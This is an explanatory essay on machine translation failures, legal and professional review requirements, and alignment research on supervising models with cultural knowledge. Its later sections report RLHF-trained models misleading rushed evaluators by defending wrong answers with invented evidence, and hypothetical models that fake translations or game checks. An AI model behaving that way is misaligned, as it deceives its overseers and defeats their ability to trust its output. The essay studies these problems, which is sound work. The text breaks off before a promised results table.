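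A careful reader of English might have suspected an error, because the sentence continued with "multilingual star, senior actress" and the actress's name. People in Karnataka could also have checked the local news. Readers abroad had fewer clues. If Siddaramaiah posted the message himself, as some outlets reported, it obviously wasn't announcing his own death. But The Siasat Daily's *Translation tool incorrectly declares CM Siddaramaiah dead, Meta apologises* attributed the post to his office, which might have issued a real announcement.

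Siddaramaiah also complained that users can't turn off or control the translations of their posts that other people see. The person who wrote a post, and knows best what it means, may therefore never see the translation, and can't correct it if they do.

On October 28, 2026, Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, posted photographs on X with a message in Japanese about meeting Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman. X's English translation replaced Rahman's name with that of Sheikh Hasina, a former prime minister who has lived in exile since an uprising in 2024. Akazawa raised the error with reporters nine days later, according to The Straits Times' *Lost in translation?* (2026). He worried that Bangladeshis might think he didn't know who their prime minister was.

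Akazawa had seen this kind of mistake three times. After he met Kuwait's oil minister online, X's translation named Qatar's energy minister instead, and its translation of a post about the US commerce secretary also contained a wrong name. X did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. The Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24 covered Akazawa's explanation the same day in *Japan minister blames X translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique* (2026), so the explanation probably reached some of the people he was worried about.

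Unlike the message from Karnataka, a sentence that names the wrong prime minister can be good English, and readers tend to trust a translation that reads well. Anyone who follows Bangladeshi politics would have known at once that the name was wrong, and the photographs would have confirmed it, but most other readers would have had no reason to doubt the name. The mistake could have had diplomatic consequences, but it was a simple error of meaning, because the Japanese post contained the right name.

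A simple program could catch many errors like this, without understanding either culture, by checking whether every person named in the source also appears in the translation. With a list of approved place names, it could also have flagged the NHK subtitles. It would have helped less in Karnataka, where the translation got both names right but confused who had died, and not at all in Virginia.

### An encyclopedia with almost no readers of its language

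Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to the Greenlandic Wikipedia over two decades. People who did not speak the language wrote much of the site with machine translation tools. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 MIT report, describes pages with grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims.

Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders. The pages contained errors of language and meaning, many of which a competent reader of Greenlandic would have seen at once.

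Wikipedia normally relies on volunteers to correct one another's articles after publication. This can work well in a language with thousands of active editors, but on the Greenlandic Wikipedia one administrator with academic training in the language had to find and delete the nonsense. Contributors who could not read what they had posted were unlikely to correct it. The errors could also spread, because translation software often learns from text on the web, and little of that text is in Greenlandic.

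The reasons given for closing the site were the risk of harm to the language and the lack of a community to protect it. Under the proposal, any remaining content would move to the Incubator, where volunteers develop Wikipedias that are not yet established. Closure was more drastic than the corrections in Virginia and Karnataka, but correcting the pages would have required people who could read them.

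### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Case | Kind of error | Who noticed | Time until someone noticed or complained | Who could have seen it from the translation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian worker, 2017 | Meaning | The police, while questioning him | Within hours of the arrest | Hardly anyone; it took the Arabic or the man's explanation |
| Virginia vaccine page, 2021 | Meaning | University students | Up to about a month | A reader of Spanish who knew the medical advice |
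| Greenlandic Wikipedia | Language and meaning | An administrator who had studied the language | Unclear, probably years for some pages | Most readers of Greenlandic |
| NHK subtitles, 2025 | Politics | An employee | The same day | A reader of Chinese who knew NHK's standards |
| Karnataka condolence message, 2025 | Meaning | The chief minister whose post it was | Within two days | A careful reader, at least in part; anyone who knew he was alive |
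| Japanese minister's post, 2026 | Meaning | The minister whose post it was | Nine days until he complained publicly | Anyone who knew who governed Bangladesh |

The times are only roughly comparable. The students in Virginia may have noticed the error well before the department removed it, and Akazawa may have known about his for days before he spoke to reporters. Nobody stopped any of these errors before publication or, in the Palestinian case, before the arrest. The NHK employee came closest, but Chinese-speaking viewers had already seen the subtitles.

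In several cases, the people who noticed the error had no formal role in checking the translation but had some way to get the organization's attention. The students knew someone with access to the state's vaccine advisers, and the two politicians could speak to the national press. If a shopkeeper in Karnataka had her condolence message mistranslated as an announcement of her own death, she could report it to Meta, but CNN would probably not cover it, and a quick apology would be much less likely.

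Anyone who knew the language could have caught the Arabic and Greenlandic errors. Catching the others also required some knowledge of the situation, but reviewers usually did not need to have grown up in the culture. For example, a Spanish speaker from Madrid who had read the US vaccine advice could have caught the error in Virginia, and a Brazilian who follows the news could have caught the one about Bangladesh.

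### The failures that nobody reported

We know about these failures because somebody noticed them, complained and persuaded a journalist or an organization to take them seriously, so they don't show that cultural errors are rare or that outsiders can catch most errors. A false report of a politician's death makes a headline, but a leaflet that addresses elderly patients too familiarly does not, and a patient who dislikes its tone may just put it down.

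Suppose translation software makes 1,000 obvious errors, such as naming the wrong prime minister, and 1,000 subtle ones, such as using an overly familiar form of address. If newspapers report one in 100 of the obvious errors but only one in 10,000 of the subtle ones, readers will hear about 10 obvious errors and probably no subtle ones. Anyone judging by the news would think the software made no errors of tone.

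The same selection affects how quickly people seem to catch errors. Siddaramaiah's case was caught in two days because he noticed the error and complained. A similar mistake could have been on a clinic's website since 2021, but it wouldn't appear in the table if nobody had found it. The average delay among known cases is therefore usually shorter than the average for all errors.

Languages with fewer readers are also likely to have more undiscovered errors. Virginia's health department used Google Translate for other languages as well as Spanish, and its 2025 guide lists Amharic, Pashto and Haitian Creole among the 12 languages it translates into most. A misleading sentence in the Amharic version of the vaccine page would have had far fewer readers than one in the Spanish version, and no group of students might have been there to report it.

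A large number of known errors can be a good sign, because it can mean that readers are able to notice them. In June 2026, Canada made an AI translation tool available throughout its federal public service (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026). In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported that the tool had made a great many errors in its first six months. The tool may be poor, but many Canadian public servants read both official languages, English and French, so they are much better placed to notice its mistakes than someone who translates a notice into a language that none of her colleagues can read.

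For the same reason, an organization can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its translations are good. It would learn more by paying qualified people to read randomly chosen pages in each language, which would also turn up errors too subtle to make the news. A health department that publishes in 12 languages could start with 240 pages, 20 in each language. It should check as many pages in Amharic as in Spanish, even though far fewer people use the Amharic ones.

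## What do laws and professional standards require of the reviewer?

A US civil rights rule requires a human translator to check some machine translations in health care. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the final rule in May 2024, with its answers to public comments, in the Federal Register (2024). One commenter cited a state website, evidently Virginia's, that told Spanish readers the COVID-19 vaccine was "not necessary".

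A rule may require only that the reviewer be human, or it may require someone who reads both languages or who knows the readers' culture. The rules below differ in which of these they require and which organizations they cover.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | A human? | Knowledge of both languages? | Knowledge of the culture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care rule, 2024 | Health organizations with federal funding, HHS itself, and public insurance marketplaces | Yes, for important or difficult texts | Yes | No |
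| US Justice Department guidance, 2025 | Federal agencies | Apparently no requirement | Apparently no requirement | Apparently no requirement |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI systems | Yes | Not by name | Not by name |
| ISO 17100, 2015 edition | Translation companies that adopt it | Yes, two | Yes | Yes |
| ISO 18587, 2017 edition | Companies that adopt it for post-editing | Yes, one | Yes | Yes |

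### The US health-care rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. HHS treats a failure to serve people with limited English as discrimination by national origin. The requirement for translations is in eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the online text of the regulation. A machine translation "must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" in any of three situations:

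- The text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

A hospital therefore can't meet the requirement with a quality score, an LLM judge or a doctor who reads a back-translation. The third situation would also cover Livingstone's notice about rubber duckies if a hospital had issued it, because its comparison is not literal. But the reviewer has to recognize such language in the source, and can't tell from a plain English "you" that its translation might be too familiar for an elderly patient.

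eCFR's *§ 92.4 Definitions* explains who counts as a qualified translator. She must have shown that she can write and understand English and at least one other language. She must translate accurately and impartially, with nothing altered, left out or put in, and her version must keep the tone and feeling of the original. She must also follow the profession's ethical principles, including confidentiality. Culture is not part of the definition.

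A reviewer can cite "tone" to correct the overfamiliar form of address. Other cultural corrections are harder to justify under the definition. Livingstone and her Mexican colleague seem to have replaced the rubber duckies with toys, which changes the message. A cautious reviewer might restore the ducks to comply with the first half of the definition, even though the toys fit the second half better because they come closer to the intended effect.

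Some commenters asked HHS to require that translators come from the communities they serve, since such people may know the local dialect and culture better. HHS agreed that cultural competency is "essential" but declined to add the requirement and left hiring to each organization. It gave the example of a Spanish word that means one thing to someone from Puerto Rico and another to someone from Mexico. That is a difference in vocabulary, which a good regional dictionary might explain, rather than a thick error.

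The same document cites national standards that recommend, but do not require, care "responsive to diverse cultural health beliefs and practices". A hospital that ignores them can still comply with the translation rule.

HHS also declined to require certification, because certificates have no consistent standard and do not exist for many languages. A hospital can choose how to assess its translators, but it must assess them. HHS later stressed that an employee's own claim to be proficient isn't enough, according to *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

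The rule also might not cover a leaflet that a language model writes in Spanish with no English original, because it defines machine translation as automated translation "between various languages". The general requirement that language services be accurate could still apply. The rule also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a translator who skims 40 pages in an hour has arguably reviewed them.

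HHS had already taken the position in 2016, before the 2024 rule, that automated translation was acceptable only if a qualified translator reviewed and edited it, according to Slator, a news site for the translation industry. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when HHS proposed the present wording in 2022, it cited studies that found error rates too high for actual use. Those studies tested older software. Current models make fewer mistakes in widely spoken languages, which weakens HHS's original reason for the rule, but the errors that remain are harder to see.

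### Is the rule still in force?

A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended protection to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the other provisions "remain in force". HHS said in a June 1, 2026 press release that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, which include the translation rule.

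A second change, to the regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, makes the future less certain. Title VI also prohibits national-origin discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. Its regulations used to cover disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than others, even unintentionally. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and HHS did the same on July 23, 2026. LeadingAge, an association of organizations that care for older people, notes that HHS's change applies only to Title VI.

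The translation rule falls under Section 1557, so it should remain in effect. It also imposes a specific duty, so proving that a hospital skipped the review doesn't require comparing how two groups were treated. Still, Section 1557's ban on national-origin discrimination comes from Title VI, and a hospital accused of breaking the rule could argue that the law covers only intentional discrimination.

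The rule therefore appears to be in force in December 2026, but it is hard to say how actively HHS enforces it for translations. In September, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over its care of a deaf patient, so it still pursues communication failures. No published case seems to have depended on an unreviewed machine translation. HHS relies partly on complaints, and a patient who reads only the translation is unlikely to complain about an error she can't see.

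### Official English and the Justice Department's guidance

On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed an order that made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 on language services. Harvard EELP's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025) records that the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance in April and issued new guidance on July 14.

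The new US Department of Justice guidance on language access mainly concerns how much federal agencies should offer in other languages. Family Voices' *Summary of US Department of Justice Language Access Guidance* (2025) describes an instruction to review earlier guidance and rescind it "if not legally mandated". The new guidance does not appear to set any qualification for the person who checks a translation.

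The order designating English as the official language also does not cancel the health-care rule. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, argues in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order and the guidance bind only federal agencies and do not change the duties of federally funded organizations. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025) notes that the order does not by itself change the services these organizations provide.

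Other agencies have since withdrawn their own guidance. On July 14, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security rescinded its 2011 guidance for the organizations it funds, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026). A hospital may therefore have to pay a translator to review its discharge instructions, while a nearby emergency shelter has no comparable rule for its evacuation notices.

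### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that humans can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of over-reliance on its output (which the Act calls automation bias), disregard that output and stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

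Most translation and text generation falls outside these articles. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring, exam grading, access to public benefits, policing and asylum decisions, but not translation. The Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that need not make a system high-risk. A city that translates its website with AI, or a publisher whose model writes a story set in Java, has no duty under Article 14 or 26 to find a competent reviewer.

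If a high-risk system works across languages, "necessary competence" could reasonably include knowing the language, because an official who can't read an applicant's statement can hardly oversee a system that evaluates it. The term could include knowledge of the culture for the same reason, but the two articles mention neither language nor culture. Article 10 of the Act does require the data behind a high-risk system to take account of the geographical setting in which people will use it, but Article 26 has no matching requirement for the overseer.

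Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, an organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. Disclosure is not required if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Read literally, this exemption would allow an editor who cannot read Bengali to review an article in Bengali. The editor would then be taking responsibility for errors she could not find, and readers would lose the label that might have made them cautious.

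The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 50 and for most high-risk uses, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2, 2028 at the latest for regulated products. The Act's consolidated text incorporates amendments, so it is the place to check for current dates.

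### What the translation profession asks of itself

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards for translation companies. A company follows them to get certified or because a client's contract requires it.

The 2015 edition of ISO 17100 comes closest to requiring knowledge of culture. One of the six competences it lists for translators is the ability to use information about the "behavioural standards, up-to-date terminology, value systems, and locale" of both cultures. The standard also requires a second person, the reviser, to compare the whole translation with the source. The reviser needs the same competences as the translator, plus experience in the subject area. A further check by someone who reads only the target text is optional.

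The standard requires a translator to be able to use information about a culture, which an outsider can do with a good reference book. To prove her qualifications, she needs one of the following: a degree in translation, a degree in another subject with two years' experience, or five years' experience. She doesn't need to have lived among the readers. A translator in Madrid with a good degree could meet the standard for a leaflet aimed at elderly people in rural Mexico.

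ISO 17100 also excludes post-edited machine translation, which has its own standard, ISO 18587. The 2017 edition of that standard requires the post-editor to have much the same competences, including the cultural one, and to produce a text comparable to a human translation. But it does not require a second person to revise the text, as ISO 17100 does for human translation, even though the post-editor may have stayed too close to the machine's draft. A client who wants a second reviser for post-edited text therefore has to ask for one. The contract should also name the edition of the standard, because ISO revises its standards periodically.

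### What a qualified bilingual can be expected to find

The health-care rule is a large improvement on review by someone who reads only English. A qualified translator can notice when "before eating" has become "after eating". But professionals miss errors too, as Sarti and colleagues found when they planted serious ones in texts for translators to edit. An official stamp saying that a human has reviewed a leaflet does not guarantee that the leaflet is correct.

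HHS may also underestimate how much subject knowledge matters. It rejected a suggestion that interpreters should have to understand the medical terms they use, reasoning that they need only convey the speaker's words accurately. HHS was addressing spoken interpreting, but in the study by Minder and colleagues, specialists corrected written abstracts better than translators did.

The legal minimum is even weaker for thick errors. Any fluent outsider can qualify as a reviewer, and nobody has measured how many of these errors fluent outsiders find. A second reviser helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two bilingual outsiders each catch 60% of the errors of meaning, and that their misses are independent. Of every 100 errors, the first misses 40 and the second catches 24 of those, so together they find 84%. If each catches only 10% of the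 thick errors, the pair finds 19%. Shared blind spots would probably lower that figure.

A reader from the community could find more of these errors, but she may not meet the US definition of a qualified translator. An elderly woman from a Mexican village who reads Spanish but no English can't qualify, even if she would quickly notice that a leaflet sounds rude. A hospital can also ask her to review the leaflet, but her review doesn't count toward meeting the legal requirement. ISO 17100's optional check of the target text alone would suit such a reader.

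### Would stricter rules leave small languages with nothing?

The main objection to a stronger requirement is that some languages have very few people who could meet it. If every translation needed a certified translator and an insider, a clinic might stop translating into those languages. Insurers and other providers also told HHS that machine translation could reduce their costs in some cases.

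A hospital may find nobody who can interpret between English and Zapotec, an Indigenous language of Mexico. For such cases, HHS changed its definition for interpreters to allow relay interpreting, in which one person interprets between Zapotec and Spanish and another between Spanish and English. HHS accepted that the extra step could reduce accuracy because the alternative might be no communication.

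It made no such change for written translation. A qualified translator still has to know English, so someone who reads Zapotec and Spanish can't officially review a Zapotec leaflet, even with a colleague who reads Spanish and English. Allowing this kind of relay review would widen the choice of reviewers while keeping the check. It might also bring in more insiders, because many people who know a small language well learned another local language before English, or never learned English.

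The rule allows some translations to be published without review. Suppose a clinic has 100 pages to publish in Zapotec and can afford to have 20 reviewed. If every page had to be reviewed, patients would get only 20. Under the rule, the clinic can have the 20 pages on consent, medicines and eligibility reviewed, and publish routine information such as opening hours without review. HHS recommends warning readers on the unreviewed pages that the translation may contain errors.

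The clinic has a harder choice if 60 of the pages are critical. It can't lawfully publish the other 40 critical pages as raw machine translations, but it can't leave patients without help, because it must take "reasonable steps" to give them meaningful access. It could have an interpreter explain those pages by telephone. HHS can consider a provider's location and the time of day when deciding what was reasonable, so a small rural clinic would not have to do as much as a city hospital.

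In emergencies, HHS also allows machine translation to be used before it is reviewed. A paramedic with no interpreter, for example, may use it immediately, as long as a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. This would be a poor general rule for medicines, because a later check can't undo a wrong dose. The rule could suit low-risk pages in languages with few speakers, where a reviewer might be available only a few days a year.

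The objection is therefore strong against a rule that treats every page alike, but much weaker against one that reserves scarce reviewers for the texts that could do the most harm. Reviewers are often scarcest in the languages where the software's output most needs review, but publishing without review isn't obviously better for small languages. HHS conceded in 2016 that machine translation could be highly unreliable for certain languages, and the Greenlandic Wikipedia filled with nonsense because almost nobody could check it.

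Sharing the cost of review would help more than lowering the standard. Commenters asked HHS to arrange a telephone interpreting contract that small providers could join, but HHS replied that it could not. A state or a group of hospitals could still pay one Zapotec reviewer to check a common set of leaflets, so that each clinic doesn't have to find its own reviewer. Some commenters warned that relatives and community groups should not be burdened with interpreting. The same concern applies to cultural review, so a hospital that asks local people to read its leaflets should pay them.

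## Can people train and supervise a model that knows the culture better than they do?

A translator who meets every legal requirement may still know less about the readers than the software she is checking. Even native speakers in *JuICE* missed many errors that they agreed were errors once Gemini had marked them. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people want, use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors.

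Developers also use human judgments to train the models, so the problem starts before a reviewer sees any text. Most experiments on this problem concern facts, computer code or people's values, and few concern cultural errors.

### How ratings become a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

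1. The model writes several answers to a request, and a person chooses the best.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Many reward models use a formula that turns the scores of two answers, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first:

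P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose raters compare two stories set in Java, one in which jasmine smells peaceful and one in which it smells eerie, and 80% prefer the peaceful one. The reward model matches this split if it scores the peaceful story 1.39 points higher, because the odds are 4 to 1 and e^1.39 is about 4.

The third step usually includes a penalty, with a weight β, for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best result under this penalty multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β). If the original model wrote both versions equally often and β is 0.5, the odds become 16 to 1, so 94% of the trained model's stories will have peaceful jasmine. If β is 0.25, 99.6% will. The eerie version almost disappears, even though one rater in five preferred it. Real training seldom reaches this result, but the calculation shows how a preference shared by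 most raters can become something the model writes almost every time. This matters for stereotypes because many of them are errors only when they recur.

### When raters reward what looks right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards, which here are applied to the jasmine story:

| Reward | Where it comes from | The story with peaceful jasmine |
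|---|---|---|
| True reward | Experts with plenty of time | Low: Javanese readers find the scent wrong for the scene |
| Human reward | A rater with limited time | High: an American rater finds it charming |
| Training reward | A reward model that imitates such raters | High |

Training directly increases only the last of these. The true reward rises with it as long as the raters judge roughly as the experts would.

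Wen and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One of their models answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward model had learned from the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. After RLHF, they approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, although it was hardly more accurate. They accepted 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47%. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes with invented evidence. In a similar test with computer programs, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

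The models were small and are now several years old, and their errors concerned facts and code. The evaluators were also rushed and could have found most of the mistakes with more time, but an American who likes the jasmine story would probably like it just as much after studying it for an hour. If most raters [approve a stereotype because they share it](#), the model will probably learn to produce it, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

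### Who does the rating?

Developers seldom say much about their raters. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that OpenAI trained an early model on the preferences of mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. They also studied four small open models, three of which were trained on preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. On 245 opinion questions, preference training moved the models' answers closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria.

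A biased reward model doesn't always pass on its bias, though. Ryan and colleagues examined a reward model that rated nearly every other country more negatively than the United States, but the language model trained with it did not seem to show the same bias.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to widen the pool of raters. In it, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the answers. The models' rankings depended on where the raters came from. One model dropped seven places among people from Asia, and another rose seven places among people from Africa.

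Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. When only men or only white people chose, those outside the group tended to be worse off. In the US sample, a panel of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population on average than a representative panel did, but worse for people who were not white, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white panel.

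PRISM covers many countries but has little data for most of them. All its participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used the data to build reward models for individual countries and obtained many comparisons for seven: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Indonesia and Bangladesh are not among them. The ratings also record which answers people liked, not whether those answers contained cultural errors. Someone in Dhaka may prefer a helpful answer with a wrong detail to a dull one without the mistake.

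### Answers that nobody offered

Hiring raters from the culture doesn't help if every answer they see has the same fault. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, the first group's choices can't show that they wanted a religious one.

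Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and gave the same everyday requests to 21 models. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The models' English answers nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to a request, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. Standard training methods could not teach models these preferences even with PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of answers from 21 different models.

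When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. So the models could write traditional answers but rarely did by default. The researchers used this method to collect over 233,000 comparisons in the five countries.

The study was about values, but the same thing could easily happen with connotation. If an Indonesian rater sees four stories in which jasmine is pleasant, she can reward only the best written one. Asking the model for variety might produce an eerie version, or four clichés. She could teach the model more by rewriting the sentence herself.

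### What the reward model learns from the ratings

A model can also learn the wrong thing from good ratings. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had reward models pick the best of four answers to questions about ten cultures. The best model was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The researchers then altered some answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. In one version they changed the cultural content but kept the culture's name. In others they kept the content but removed the name, changed the language or rephrased the sentence. The strongest reward models responded mainly to the change in content, and weaker ones more to the superficial changes. A weak reward model might therefore give a story a higher score for mentioning Indonesia often, regardless of what the story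 says about jasmine.

The 76.5% figure is probably weak evidence about thick errors. For some questions, the researchers produced wrong answers by giving a model material about a different culture, such as that of the United States or Mexico, and a reader could catch many of those with a reference book. Students checked the benchmark by reading background material and GPT-4's back-translations, with guidance from two translation experts. That procedure would be better suited to catching a false date than a false connotation. *CRISP* (2026), a more recent project on reward models for social situations, also cites growing evidence that reward models that perform well in general do not necessarily do well on preferences that depend on culture.

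### A language that no supervisor speaks

Someone who knows Java could correct the ratings of the jasmine story. In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked what would happen if there were no such person. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, he imagines a model trained on plenty of text in English and Klingon, an alien language from *Star Trek*. None of the texts are translations of each other, and nobody speaks both languages.

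The model has to learn a lot about what Klingon phrases mean to predict Klingon text well, so it should be able to explain them in English. But it was trained to produce likely text, not to report what it has learned. If someone asks for a translation, it may write something that only sounds like one.

Human feedback can't correct this, because the rater doesn't know Klingon either. Suppose one model translates faithfully and another invents equally sensible English. The rater can judge only the English, so both get the same ratings. Asking for the same translation twice, or for a back-translation, would expose a model that invents something new each time, but not one that is consistently wrong. A model can easily be consistent about a connotation, since it only has to answer every time that jasmine means peace.

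Christiano thinks hiring better-informed raters will eventually fail as a remedy, because future models will learn things from their own experience that no person knows, such as why a business plan is likely to work. Their users will then have to either trust them or judge them only by results, and some of what people care about is hard to measure.

The argument is much weaker for Indonesian, which millions of people speak along with another language. It applies better to languages such as Greenlandic, where qualified raters are scarce. But even in widely spoken languages, models can do things they don't do by default. Current models could rhyme the wolf's couplet from the Soviet comedy, but most did so only when the request mentioned that the line was famous, so someone had to know to mention it.

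### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to study this problem while experts still exist. Researchers "sandwich" a model between two groups, one that knows less about the task than the model and one that knows more. The first group supervises the model with whatever help the researchers can devise, and the second group then judges how well the supervision worked. The experts can't take part in the supervision, because then the experiment would show only that expert advice is useful.

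One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French. The supervisors would be fluent in one language and know little or nothing of the other, with perhaps only a dictionary to help them. They would try to train the model as well as people fluent in both could.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the result of such an experiment as the gap between supervision by non-experts and by experts. If U is the score without help, A the score with help and E the experts' score, the share of the gap that the help closes is

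(A − U) / (E − U)

For example, suppose outsiders catch 10 of 100 thick errors alone and 25 with help, while insiders catch 70. The help closes a quarter of the gap (15 of 60 errors).

Translation and culture suit this design because experts are easy to find and can easily be left out of the supervision. For example, an American editor can supervise stories set in Java without speaking to anyone from there, and Javanese readers can grade them later. The task is also a realistic test because no simple program can do the grading.

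The experts must also know more than the model, and *JuICE* suggests that they no longer do for language mistakes and checkable facts. Native speakers are a better standard for connotation and missing context, [where AI judges still miss most errors](#). A sandwiching experiment would therefore be most informative about thick errors, which are also the ones outsiders most need help with.

### Three kinds of help and the smell of jasmine

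Cotra suggests several ways to help the weaker group, including splitting a problem among many people and having models explain themselves more simply. Alignment researchers have also proposed debates between models, and Christiano suggests asking for consequences that a person can check. These proposals weren't designed to catch cultural errors, but the jasmine story gives an idea of how well they would work. Suppose an American editor has to approve the story and nobody from Java is available.

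The editor, or a program, breaks "Is this story right for Indonesian readers?" into smaller questions, such as whether jasmine grows in Java, whether people there like its scent, and whether the sentence is grammatical. The answer to each is yes, so the story passes. Asking what a sudden smell of jasmine suggests to Javanese readers would expose the error, but someone who thinks to ask that already half suspects the answer.

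She could ask a model the same question about every detail in the story. She would then learn about the jasmine, but the answers might also attribute symbolism to the rice, the rain and a passing cat. If she got 30 confident explanations for 30 details, she would still have to decide which ones matter. Splitting the review into parts helps when correct parts make a correct whole, as they often do in a contract or a calculation. In the jasmine story, each part is fine on its own, but the combination is wrong.

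In debate, two models generate arguments for opposite answers, and a person decides which answer is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. One model's argument is that jasmine in this scene signals a spirit's presence. The other's is that Javanese brides wear jasmine, which is also true. The editor must then judge which association is stronger in a city street at night, and no single quotation can prove either case.

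Christiano foresaw this difficulty. If one model translates the Klingon word "qapla" as "great success" and the other as "minor success", the evidence is spread over many passages that also need interpreting. A model may also be unable to identify the texts from which it learned a word's meaning, just as fluent speakers usually can't.

Still, the editor would have learned from the debate that jasmine might be a problem, which she would never have noticed alone. She would then know what to ask if she could reach one Javanese reader for five minutes, so debate may be more useful for finding questions than for settling them.

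Christiano himself suggests training a helper model to explain Klingon phrases. A person reads the explanations and tries to predict the next word of a real Klingon text. The predictions can be checked against the text, and the helper is rewarded when they are good. Later, the person uses the same helper to judge translations.

For the jasmine story, the editor could read passages from Indonesian fiction that stop just after someone smells jasmine, and guess what happens next. If the helper has told her that the scent is peaceful, she will expect the character to relax, but often he will look over his shoulder instead. An explanation that mentions spirits would lead to better guesses. This is the most promising of the three for a thick error, because it tests the explanation against what Indonesian writers wrote rather than another model's assessment.

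The choice of texts would matter a great deal. If she read travel brochures, she would learn that jasmine is delightful. Since she doesn't read Indonesian, she would also depend on a translation that might already have softened the scene.

The helper could also give away the answer instead of explaining the text. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that if the next word is "pineapple", the helper could say that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The prediction would be right, but the person would learn nothing about the rest of the passage. Christiano, who called the whole idea a "vague hope", recognised that it depends on favouring honest explanations over such tricks, and that nobody had a credible way to ensure this.

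### What researchers have measured

No published experiment appears to have tested sandwiching in full on translation or culture. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports the first sandwiching experiment, in which people answered hard questions by chatting with an unreliable model. The method worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". In the 2026 study, which used software design, people who could not program told a model what they wanted, and experts evaluated the result.

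In the closest experiment on translation, Ki, Duh and Carpuat gave English speakers [aids for judging Spanish messages](#). The participants never consulted the bilinguals who had decided which messages were safe. One of the aids, question tables, closed just under a third of the gap between the participants' unaided accuracy and full agreement with the bilinguals. But the participants didn't train a model, and the errors involved meaning rather than culture.

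Debate has had a test on culture, though without human judges. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, used 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Two small models decided whether the characters had behaved properly, criticized each other's answers and decided again. If they still disagreed, a larger model chose. These are the results for one pair:

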